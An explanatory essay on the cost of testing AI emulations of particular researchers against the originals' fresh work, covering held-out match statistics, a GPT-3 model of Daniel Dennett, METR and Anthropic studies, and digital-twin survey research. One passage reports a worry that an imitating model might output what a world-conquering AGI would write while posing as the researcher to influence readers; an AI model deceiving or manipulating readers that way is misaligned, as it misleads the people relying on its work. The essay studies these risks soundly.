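# The cost of checking emulated researchers against fresh work by the originals

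## What an emulated researcher is and why its work on new problems needs checking

An emulated researcher, or emulation, is an AI system that does research as one particular living person would. That person is called the original. The idea comes up mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because alignment has few experienced researchers and a lot of work for them. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* raises the concern that AI will speed up the building of more powerful systems while safety work stays at a human pace, since "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them". Emulating the good researchers who already exist is one proposed remedy.

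### From a prompt to a brain upload

The ideal emulated researcher is a mind upload, a scan of a person's brain that runs as a program on a computer. *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a post from March 2023 or earlier, starts from this ideal. It describes uploading the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the older alignment groups, and at some other productive groups, with their consent. Thousands of copies would then run orders of magnitude faster than a brain and might solve alignment in years or even months.

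The technology for that does not exist, so the post proposes a cheap substitute, which is to fine-tune the strongest available language model on everything the person has ever written. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller body of text. It would be repeated whenever a better model came out. According to the post, the result would be an "incomplete but useful" replica that could look for ways around a set of confinement measures, explain how somebody's simple solution to alignment might go wrong, or summarise a technical paper for a reporter.

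As a first proof of concept, the post suggests using just a prompt, which takes even less work. Its sample prompt tells ChatGPT to imagine that it is the world's top alignment expert, with a security background and a belief that misaligned AI threatens everyone. Many people might share these opinions and skills, so there is no original to check the output against. The idea of a faithful emulation applies only when the system imitates a particular person.

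*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) describes a way to emulate a person that falls between working from their writings and scanning their brain. Through imitation learning, a system would learn from scratch to predict what the person will do in given circumstances, using a record of their actions and readings from their brain. The brain readings make prediction much easier, perhaps too easy, because the system could simply read off a choice the person has just made. The trainers would therefore supply older and older readings as training goes on, so that the system has to work out the choice itself. A working emulation would run faster with more computing power, and the post mentions alignment research at a hundred times the present speed. That speed is a hope, since the post sketches a plan and reports no experiment.

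John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, gives the simplest argument for emulating researchers in a post that is mostly about the limits of doing so. He argues that simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have done, and may do better because they can run faster than real time. He also argues that imitation is a simple training target, and about as well aligned as the people being imitated. He sets aside the separate risk that training produces a system with aims its trainers didn't intend. Both arguments depend on the copy being accurate. A system that only sounds like a careful researcher on familiar subjects may not do as well as that researcher on an unfamiliar one.

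### Why agreement with past work is weak evidence

One way to test an emulation is to give it a problem that the original researcher solved years ago and see whether it reaches the same answer. This is worth doing because it takes almost none of the original's time and an emulation that fails is probably a poor one. Passing is much weaker evidence that an emulation is good.

If an emulated researcher is trained on everything the person wrote, its agreement with the person's old answers may just be recall. Holding back a few papers helps only somewhat, because the underlying language model has probably seen much of the public web, where the same papers may appear alongside talks, reviews and follow-up work that reveal their conclusions.

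Wentworth's argument about generalisation would apply even if no old answer had leaked. He imagines prompting a GPT-style model for one of his own posts from the year 2050. If he has by then become the sort of researcher who repeats the same things for decades, the model can predict the post easily, but the post is not worth having. Otherwise the post contains something that nobody has figured out yet, and the model has to produce text unlike the writing it learned from. Useful output therefore has to lie outside the distribution of existing writing, which is the range of text on which people have seen the model do well. A test on solved problems stays inside that range.

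He also sees a danger in a model that generalises too well. It might conclude that by 2050 an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has taken over the world, and then return what such an AGI would write while posing as Wentworth, presumably to influence the reader. The model therefore has to generalise far enough but not too far, and nobody knows how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. He advises asking for work from the very near future and reading it before going on.

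An upload avoids this danger because the simulated researchers live in a stable simulated environment that no AGI takes over. Prompting cannot do the same, because it only conditions the model on text, which the model then continues in the most likely way. A world in which the takeover never happens is a counterfactual, and getting the model to simulate it would require changing the model's internals.

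Wentworth expresses the general limit in bits of optimisation. If humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving AGI on its present path, it needs five bits of help, since two to the fifth power is 32. A chance of about one in a million would require twenty bits. He treats the number of bits as a direct measure of how far the imitation has to go beyond existing writing, and concludes that imitation can supply only a limited number. One commenter under the post objected that an unlikely world need not be hard for a model to write about. For example, a particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is extremely improbable but easy to describe. The objection seems right, and it weakens bits as a general measure of distance. It has less force against the simpler point about new work, because solving an open problem is hard for the model even if the world in which it is set is ordinary.

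How well a learned imitation carries over to new problems depends on what training has produced. A brain simulation would carry over because the same brain is at work on the new task. Nobody can say in advance whether a learned imitation will, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes up an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, that gives grounds for doubt. A program that simulates a person has to produce only one thing the person might do. Prediction is harder. The record contains only the one action the person took, so the trainers score the system on the probability it gave to that action. Getting such probabilities from a simulation would require running it many times and counting the outcomes. Training may therefore favour something smarter than the person, which plays the part without being a simulation of the person. Yudkowsky compares such a system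 to an alien actress, who may be flawless in every scene she has rehearsed without this telling the audience much about what she would do without a script.

The post accepts the argument but offers a way around it. If what the system can observe fully determined a person's behaviour, there would be only one outcome to predict, and predicting it would be no harder than simulating it. This is why the plan uses brain data. The post still names generalisation as the main bottleneck. In the comments, a sceptic said that generalisation beyond the training data has long been a notorious problem in machine learning and that they knew of little progress on it. The post's author replied that it is improving in practice and that theorists now understand it better. Neither had a test of an emulation to support their view. A language model fine-tuned on someone's papers has no brain data, so the sceptic's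 doubt applies in full to the kind of emulation that people can build now.

Even an excellent copy would become less accurate over time. The same post predicts that a one-time upload would drift from the original's state of mind unless it kept studying the original, and a commenter added that a copy running much faster than its original would probably diverge quickly. If an emulation agreed with its original last year but has since done the equivalent of decades of research, that agreement is weak evidence that the two would still agree.

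### A good answer and the original's answer

Someone who receives work from an emulation can ask whether the answer is good and whether the original researcher would have given it. These are separate questions, and people often need to answer only the first.

In 2026 Anthropic described, on its Alignment Science Blog, AI agents that work as automated alignment researchers. On deception, one of ten alignment failures in the study, the agents' methods improved safety benchmarks while preserving the model's capability. The best method also held up in a multi-turn audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic scored methods by the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that they closed. None of these measurements depends on what a particular person would have done. When a measurement can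 settle whether an answer works, or a program can check a mathematical proof, the answer doesn't need to resemble anyone's thinking.

Suppose instead that a laboratory can fund only one of two research projects, and that nobody will know for three years which was the better choice. Ana has a long record of good judgement on such decisions, so the laboratory asks her emulation, which recommends the first project. The laboratory cannot test the recommendation now, so its only reason to follow it is the belief that Ana would have recommended the same. If she would have chosen the second project, the laboratory has no good reason to follow the recommendation, even if the first project later turns out well.

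Whether an answer is the one Ana would give and whether it is good are separate questions. An emulation that reproduces her blind spot can give the same bad answer she would. Another might give a good answer that she would not, using an argument that would never have occurred to her. Likeness also matters to the safety case for emulation, because Wentworth's reasons for thinking that copies are no worse than people, and about as well aligned, apply only to work that the people could have produced.

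A match is a judgment, by a standard fixed in advance, that the emulation's answer is one the original could have reached. The two answers need not be identical, because Ana herself might recommend a different project on a different day, or reach the same recommendation for other reasons. The standard has to be fixed in advance because anyone who sets it after seeing both answers can loosen it until they match.

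### The direct test and its price

We can find out what the original researcher would have said about a new problem by asking them to solve it without seeing the emulation's solution. The result is called a fresh solution. Once the original has read the emulation's recommendation, nobody can tell what they would have thought without it.

A commenter under *Project “MIRI as a Service”* suggested testing an emulation by looking at how far its answers differ from those of the researcher it imitates, and by having the researcher rate it as a substitute for himself or herself on several dimensions. The researcher can rate the model just by reading its answers, but has to produce new answers if the two are to be compared on new problems.

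A comment under Wentworth's post brings the researcher in later, while the emulation is in use. It describes an imitation that never reaches far into the future. The simulated researcher wakes up again and again at the same date, with a written record of all earlier work and no memory of it. This keeps the imitation closer to familiar ground, and the system "can occasionally query the real researcher" to confirm that its predictions are still on track. (Drawing those occasions at random would keep the system from choosing the easy ones.)

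Both proposals use up the original researcher's time, which emulation is meant to save. Suppose a typical problem takes Ana 40 hours and her emulation has answered 50 of them. If she checks every answer against a fresh solution of her own, she spends the same 2,000 hours she would have spent without the emulation, plus the time it takes to compare, so she would have done better without it. She also no longer needs the emulation's answer to any problem she has checked, because she has her own.

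At the hoped-for hundredfold speed, one copy gets through a hundred problems in the time the researcher takes to solve one, so even if she did nothing but write fresh solutions, she could check only one per cent of its answers. With a thousand copies running, she could check one answer in a hundred thousand. Any workable scheme therefore has to accept most of the emulation's answers based on a few comparisons, and neither comment includes an estimate of how many would be enough or how many hours of her time they would take.

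## What one fresh solution costs and how much it shows

Checking an emulation's answer against the original researcher's takes the researcher more time than just solving the problem. The comparison also shows less than one might expect from that effort, because the researcher might have answered differently in another week.

### The steps of one comparison

Ana's emulation advises her laboratory on what to fund. To start the comparison, a colleague can draw a problem at random from those the emulation has worked on. Ana should not choose it herself, because she would probably pick something she looks forward to and may already have half an answer. The colleague then has to write the problem out in full, including what resources Ana may use and what form her answer should take. Researchers rarely have their problems written out this way, because they carry most of the background in their heads.

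Both sides then need the same starting information. The nonprofit METR has a similar need in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks it sets for AI agents. It generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools, and it keeps the tasks self-contained so that neither needs outside knowledge. METR warns that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiar code. A test of an emulation can't strip out Ana's background, because the emulation should reproduce it. Testers can still give both sides the same papers and data, up to the same date. If Ana heard an unpublished result at a conference last week, she and the emulation may disagree only because she knew more. Ana may need half a day to read the material, which the emulation reads in minutes.

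Even when both sides have the same information, a comparison is unfair if one side gets more attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents could train a model, see its score and revise the method for up to 48 hours. The human researchers submitted a written idea and could not revise it. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures that the humans worked on, but the authors do not treat this as a direct comparison.

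Ana also can't see the emulation's answer until she has finished. Colleagues who have read it can't discuss the problem with her, and if the laboratory acts on the answer, she will probably hear about it. The laboratory therefore has to either wait for her to finish or keep the answer secret from her in the meantime. If Ana works first, the secrecy is unnecessary, provided that nobody adds her answer to the emulation's record, but the laboratory still has to wait.

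Solving takes most of the hours, and in research most of those are spent on ideas that fail. METR tried to estimate how much human work it takes to make progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one-per-cent gain in speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If the figure is roughly right, a fresh solution that fits on one page can still take Ana a week, because she also has to try the ideas that fail.

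Comparing the two answers is quicker, though it takes judgement. Chen and colleagues print the best human idea and the best AI idea for reducing deception side by side. Both train a model on its own honest answers so that it gives the same answer under pressure as it does in neutral circumstances. The human idea concentrates the training on prompts where the model gave way to pressure. The AI idea adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The two ideas would match if the judge compared their mechanisms, but not if the judge compared their training recipes. That study didn't involve emulation, but a judge of Ana's emulation would face the same choice, and has to make it before seeing either answer.

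Finally, while Ana solves a problem that her emulation has already answered, she puts aside one that nobody has answered. Her pay understates that loss. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to researchers in the Anthropic study, 40 hours come to $6,000, which a laboratory can easily afford, but it can't hire a second Ana. If she spends four hours reading the packet, 40 solving the problem, two explaining her answer to the judge and four getting back into her own project, one comparison takes 50 hours of her time, a quarter more than the problem alone. The ten extra hours are a guess. On a problem that takes her an hour, even half that overhead would take five times as long as the solving.

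### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) carried out most of these steps with the philosopher Daniel Dennett as the original. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They wrote ten questions on themes from his work, such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered all ten before the team generated the model's answers. His answers were 40 to 122 words long and totaled 745 words.

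The team called the model DigiDan and collected four answers from it to each question. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. They also trimmed the answers to about the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform, so that details such as quotation marks would not reveal which answers came from the model.

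Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it, then saw each question with five answers in random order and picked the one they thought was his. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and the 80 per cent or more that the researchers had predicted. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well (48 per cent). Ninety-eight members of the public, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, got an average of 1.2 questions right out of five, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

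If an expert recognises Dennett's answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses blindly in the rest, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8*k*. The experts' score of 0.51 gives a *k* of about 0.39, so on this simple model they recognised Dennett's answer about two times in five. Real experts can also rule out some answers and guess among the others, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The score measures how well the experts could tell Dennett's answers from the model's, not how often the model agreed with him. The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 per cent right. Some participants later explained that Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames. A difference like that can identify the model's answer even when the opinions are the same. The experts also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for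 how much it resembled what Dennett might say, which comes closer to measuring how well the model matched him. His own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's 2.34. One of the two lowest-rated answers, at 1.20, claimed that nobody can treat a dog badly, any more than they can a stone.

The experts did worst on the question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer, the number expected from guessing. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, according to which some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and eight chose another of the model's answers. After talking to participants, the authors concluded that Dennett's reply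 seemed to conflict with some of his early work, which readers could take as an invitation to ascribe beliefs to machines quite freely.

Dennett then told the authors that he wished he had added a sentence insisting that chess-playing computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. A judge comparing his original reply with the model's claim about existing robots would have recorded a mismatch. With the extra sentence, the same judge might have recorded a match, although Dennett's opinion had not changed. A fresh solution is therefore a noisy reference, because it is one sample of the answers the original could have given.

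Dennett probably spent a few hours at most on his 745 words. He could work quickly partly because the questions covered subjects he had written about for decades, so he could restate what he already thought. An original working on a new research problem has to find out what he or she thinks, and a longer answer gives more opportunities to leave out a sentence.

### How often people agree with themselves

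Judging how noisy a fresh solution is requires knowing the original's self-consistency, which is how often they would give the same answer on a second attempt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this for survey answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in questionnaires and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later the same people answered again. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, their answers matched their earlier ones 79.5 per cent of the time.

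The team also simulated each person by giving a language model that person's own material, with the test questions removed, and asking it to answer in his or her place. The first version of the paper, in 2024, reported that simulations built from the interviews were 85 per cent as accurate as the people's own repeats. In a later version, which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, the interview simulations gave the person's answer 69.4 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent as often as the people repeated themselves. Simulations that also had the person's other survey answers reached 72.8 per cent, or 92 per cent of the people's own rate.

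Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's self-consistency is fair, since nobody can expect a simulation to predict people better than they repeat themselves. But the ratio makes simulations look better than they are, because a guess that uses no information about the person also scores high. Park and colleagues report that always guessing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3 per cent of the time. By the same division, that guess is 75 per cent as accurate as the person's own repeat. The better simulations cover 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between that guess and the person's own repeat, or about two thirds.

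The simulations did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. The simulations given the most material were off by 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone, which was off by 0.28. Accuracy about stated attitudes didn't carry over to what people did with money. Similarly, an emulation that states Ana's opinions well might choose experiments quite unlike hers.

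An emulation can match a researcher's fresh answers more often than her own repeated answers match each other. Suppose Ana would recommend the first of two projects on 80 per cent of days and the second on the rest. Two independent attempts of hers would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An emulation that varied exactly as she does would match her fresh answer just as often. One that always recommended the first project would match her 80 per cent of the time, though it would be a less faithful copy. So a match rate of 68 per cent could come from a perfect emulation, but nobody can tell whether it does without some idea of how much Ana herself varies.

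It is easy to measure how much a person's answers to survey questions vary, because each answer takes seconds and people forget what they ticked two weeks ago. Nobody can measure this in the same way for a research problem. Once Ana has worked on a problem for 40 hours, she remembers her solution, and if a colleague asked her to solve it again she would mostly repeat it. The colleague could wait until she had forgotten, but that might take years, and by then she would have learned things that change her answer. A second attempt would also take another 40 hours. Testers can measure how much the emulation varies on a problem, because its operators can start it from the same state as often as they like, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did when they took four answers to each question.

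A rough substitute is to look at how much competent people differ on one problem. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Much of the spread came from reasonable choices about method, such as which other facts about the players to take into account; the teams used 21 different combinations.

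If we pick two of the 29 teams at random, the chance that they agree on whether the effect is significant is 56 per cent. Ana would presumably agree with herself more often than with a stranger, because she would bring the same habits to both attempts, but nobody knows how much more often. If she had led one of the nine teams and her emulation had reached the same result as the other twenty, the mismatch would have been only weak evidence of a bad emulation. If she and her emulation had both agreed with the majority, that would have been weak evidence of a good one, since most competent analysts would have given that answer anyway. The noise is smaller for problems with one right answer that careful people reach, and larger for problems that depend on judgement. One comparison shows little in either case, so a test needs several problems.

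### Why long problems rarely get a human answer

Organisations that pay people to solve problems for comparison with AI get fewer human solutions as the problems get longer. METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and estimated that 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The previous set had 14 tasks of that length, six of them with measured times.

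Part of the reason is money. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the people who wrote METR's original paper said the team had made about as few tasks as it could because good ones are very expensive. It had already spent more than $150,000 on human attempts. That is almost $900 for each of the 170 tasks in the set at that time, all but 14 of which were shorter than eight hours.

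METR has since moved on to harder tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer to finish, with the times again estimated. An estimate is enough for METR, which only needs to know how hard a task is. It can't be used to test an emulation of Ana, because an estimate of how long she would take contains no answer to compare with the emulation's.

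METR can also handle failure more easily. For most tasks it averages the times of the people who succeeded, and if one person fails, another can try. No one else can supply Ana's answer, so if she gives up after 40 hours, that time has produced no finished solution to compare, though her unfinished attempt may have some use.

For the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures in question. Each could pick the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea. A second expert reviewed every submission and could ask for changes or reject it, and a new researcher replaced anyone whose submission was rejected. The study ended up with 30 ideas, which would have taken 240 hours if every researcher had used the full time. At $150 an hour, they would have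 cost $36,000, not counting the reviewers' time. The ideas were written proposals, which Chen and colleagues then implemented themselves. Ana's 40-hour problem is five times as long as the limit for one idea, and she would have to do the implementation too.

The quality of a human answer also depends on how hard the person tries. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures models against METR's human results, and its author notes in a comment that METR has acknowledged not giving its human testers very strong incentives. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the post's method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. An original who treats a comparison as a chore creates a similar error, because the emulation is then penalized for not matching an answer the original wouldn't have stood by in real work.

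Some originals may refuse to do the fresh work. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that refusals had undermined one of its own experiments. An earlier study had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a larger one, which grew to 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those whom METR surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks probably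 contributed.

The new results suggested that AI now saved programmers from the earlier study 18 per cent of their time and new recruits 4 per cent. Both margins of error included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. A test that let Ana turn down problems would have the same gap, because she would be most tempted to turn down the long, tedious ones, where her emulation saves her the most time.

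Ruling out AI altogether may not even give the right reference. If Ana now does all her research with AI tools, an answer she produces without them won't reflect how she works. If she uses the model her emulation runs on, the two may agree because of the model rather than because the emulation resembles her. Chen and colleagues let their researchers use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but required the concept to be the researcher's own. A test of an emulation could adopt that rule and give Ana an assistant built on a different model from the emulation's. Her hours would still be hard to count, since some programmers in METR's experiment had trouble saying how long a task had taken when they did other work while waiting for an AI agent.

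## How many problems to hold out

Testing an emulation requires a set of held-out problems, whose fresh solutions the testers keep from the emulation and use only for the test. The size of the set limits what the laboratory can conclude, even when every answer matches.

### What an unbroken run of matches shows

Suppose Ana solves ten held-out problems and her emulation matches her on all ten. The laboratory wants to know the mismatch rate, the share of all such problems on which the emulation's answer would not match hers. That rate could still be above zero. An emulation that fails on one problem in ten would match all ten about 35 per cent of the time. One that fails on every second problem would do so about once in a thousand attempts, so the laboratory can rule that out.

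Statisticians usually draw the line at one chance in twenty. If the mismatch rate is *m* and each problem is a separate random draw, the chance of *n* matches in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an emulated researcher has no failures on *n* held-out problems, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because any higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. For more than about 30 problems, 3/*n* is a close approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this shortcut when they read a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

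The table converts the bound into Ana's time. It assumes that the problems are longer than before, taking her 80 hours each including overhead, and that she works on nothing else for 40 hours a week.

| Held-out problems, all matched | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Ana's time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 26% | 20 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 2.3 years |
| 299 | 1% | 11.5 years |

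Halving the bound roughly doubles the work. A single mismatch raises the bound from 26 to 39 per cent with ten problems, and from 9.5 to 15 per cent with 30. A laboratory that wants a 5 per cent bound and room for one mismatch has to plan for 93 problems instead of 59, which takes another 68 weeks of Ana's time. It probably does need the room, since Ana wouldn't always match herself.

The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the mismatch rate. If the laboratory initially treated every possible rate as equally likely, then after ten straight matches it would expect a rate of one in twelve, or 8 per cent, well below the bound of 26 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from an informative prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people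 already know. For Ana's emulation, that might include its results on her old problems. But emulated researchers have no track record, so the prior would mostly be opinion, and a sceptic could fairly ask for the bound instead.

### Getting more out of each problem

A verdict of match or mismatch doesn't record how close the two answers were. An emulation that barely matches on ten problems gets the same record as one that matches easily on all ten. A judge could instead score each answer from 0 to 100 and count a match when the score passes a threshold set beforehand.

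How much scoring saves depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose they follow a bell curve and 10 per cent fall below the line. To estimate that 10 per cent equally well, a record of matches and mismatches needs about 1.6 times as many problems as the scores do, or 2.9 times as many if the judge already knows how widely the scores vary. At 1.6, about 19 scored problems would give as good an estimate as 30 recorded only as matches or mismatches, and Ana would save 22 weeks. The saving shrinks or disappears if the emulation is nearly perfect on most problems and wildly wrong on a few, because good scores on the ordinary problems are then weak evidence about the rare failures.

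Ana can also save time by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using the sequential probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The laboratory chooses a mismatch rate it would accept and one it would refuse, say 5 and 30 per cent, and allows a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. A match is then 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, times as likely from the better emulation as from the worse one, and a mismatch is 0.30/0.05, or six, times as likely from the worse one. The laboratory starts at even odds, multiplies the odds for the better emulation by 1.36 after each match and divides them by six after each mismatch, and stops when they reach 19 to 1 either way.

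Ten straight matches bring the odds to 21 to 1 for the lower mismatch rate, so the laboratory accepts the emulation after 20 weeks. Two mismatches in the first four problems bring the odds to at least 19 to 1 for the higher rate, so a bad emulation can fail within four to eight weeks. After one early mismatch the test continues, but the emulation then needs 16 matches to pass instead of ten.

A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 24 problems. The sequential test averages about 14 when the true mismatch rate is 5 per cent and about 10 when it is 30 per cent, which saves Ana 20 or 28 weeks. It is less useful when the rate is in between, because an emulation with a mismatch rate of about one in seven has roughly an even chance of passing. The laboratory has to fix the two rates and the stopping rule before Ana begins. If it stops whenever the results look good, it will accept too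 many bad emulations.

### Problems of the kind the emulation will face

These calculations apply one mismatch rate to every problem, so they assume that the held-out problems are a random draw from those the emulation will later face. If Ana's held-out problems are all funding decisions and the laboratory then asks her emulation to design experiments, thirty matches put no limit on its mismatch rate for the designs.

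Even a random draw can leave a rare kind of problem almost untested. Suppose 70 per cent of the emulation's work is funding decisions, 20 per cent is experiment design and 10 per cent is reviewing proofs. A random set of 30 problems would contain about 21 funding decisions, six experiment designs and three proof reviews. If the emulation matched on all of them, the upper bound on its mismatch rate would be 9.5 per cent overall, but 13 per cent for funding decisions, 39 per cent for experiment design and 63 per cent for proof reviews. The laboratory would have learned very little about the proof reviews, even if mistakes there would do the most harm.

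It could instead draw a set number of problems of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. Ana would then spend her hours on the problems where a mistake would matter, but she would have to solve 90 problems, which would take almost three and a half years, to get a bound of 9.5 per cent for each of the three kinds. She could solve fewer if success on one kind of problem predicted success on another.

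### What digital twins show about new questions

The best evidence on this question comes from surveys of ordinary people. This research uses digital twins, which are language models that each answer questions as one particular person would, based on a record of what that person has said. The simulations by Park and colleagues are an example.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The team held out 88 questions from a pricing study and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. When the same people answered these again, they scored 82 per cent for agreement with their first answers, with partial credit for near misses. Their digital twins scored about 72 per cent.

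A group at Columbia University then invited the same people back to answer entirely new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report 19 studies with 164 preregistered outcomes and 1,784 participants, on topics including hiring algorithms, misinformation and privacy. Each twin had its person's answers to the earlier questions and then answered the same new questions as that person.

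The twins scored 0.748, where 1 is a perfect prediction, barely above the 0.746 the same model scored with only 14 demographic facts about each person. It scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Changing the settings or the underlying model helped little, and the best version reached 0.23.

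A laboratory could run the same control on Ana's emulation without asking her for more work. It would give the held-out problems to the underlying model without any of her material. If that model matched her nearly as often as the emulation did, the matches would mostly show that competent researchers agree on those problems.

People tend to stay with whatever option they get by doing nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. In the Columbia study, twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known published experiment but did not show it in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably absorbed the published result in training. A test built from Ana's old problems would have the same weakness.

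Twins do better when the held-out questions resemble the ones they have already seen. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey. They set aside 183 of its questions at random and gave the twins up to 728 others, along with basic facts about each person. A twin asked about someone's work had therefore probably seen that person's other answers about work. The best correlation was 0.59. In the model they examined most closely, personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the Columbia study. The two studies used different models and questions, so the novelty of the questions may not explain the whole gap between 0.59 and 0.20.

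In the latest version of the Park study, the simulations' accuracy depended on the kind of question, even within one group of people. On personality traits, the simulations with the most material correlated 0.86 with people's own scores, close to the 0.95 those people reached on a second attempt. On the economic games, where the simulations had done badly, those built from interviews and surveys reached only 0.45 to 0.50, below the 0.56 of simulations built only from demographic facts. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten, which probably explains part of the simulations' success on attitudes.

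This version also addresses one of Peng's complaints. On survey questions, the richer simulations agreed with the person they simulated roughly ten percentage points more often than with a generic simulation, so they captured something specific to that person.

Newer models still have difficulty with decisions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models on the 17 tasks that Toubia's group had held out. Accuracy was 68 to 72 per cent, but most correlations for individual items were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested on 12 of the experiments whether twins could predict which people would depart from their group's average. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on how the wording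 of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but gave almost no information about who would depart from it (0.003).

Wang and colleagues also calculate that when researchers combine twins' predictions with real answers to estimate an average, the largest possible cut in the variance is the square of the correlation. In their best experiment, the correlation was 0.26, which allowed a cut of 7 per cent. The Columbia figure of 0.20 would allow about 4 per cent, so a survey team would still need nearly all its respondents.

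Several other studies found that models good at reproducing people's stated opinions are worse at reproducing their choices. *SimBench* (2025) compares models with groups of people on 20 datasets, and the models do best on stated opinions and worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), simulated people reproduced personality questionnaires but not the pattern of errors that real people make on reasoning tests. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), simulated travellers given 60 booking tasks chose the cheapest option 80 per cent of the time, and the incomes in their profiles had only a weak effect on their choices.

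A twin can fail even on questionnaires when it is built from limited data about the person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that giving models people's social-media posts did not consistently improve predictions of their personality answers. The models did best on people near the average, so a low average error could hide failures on unusual people. This matters because a laboratory is unlikely to emulate an average researcher. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a more successful method, but its evidence supports transfer only to new people and products within one pricing task, not to other kinds of question.

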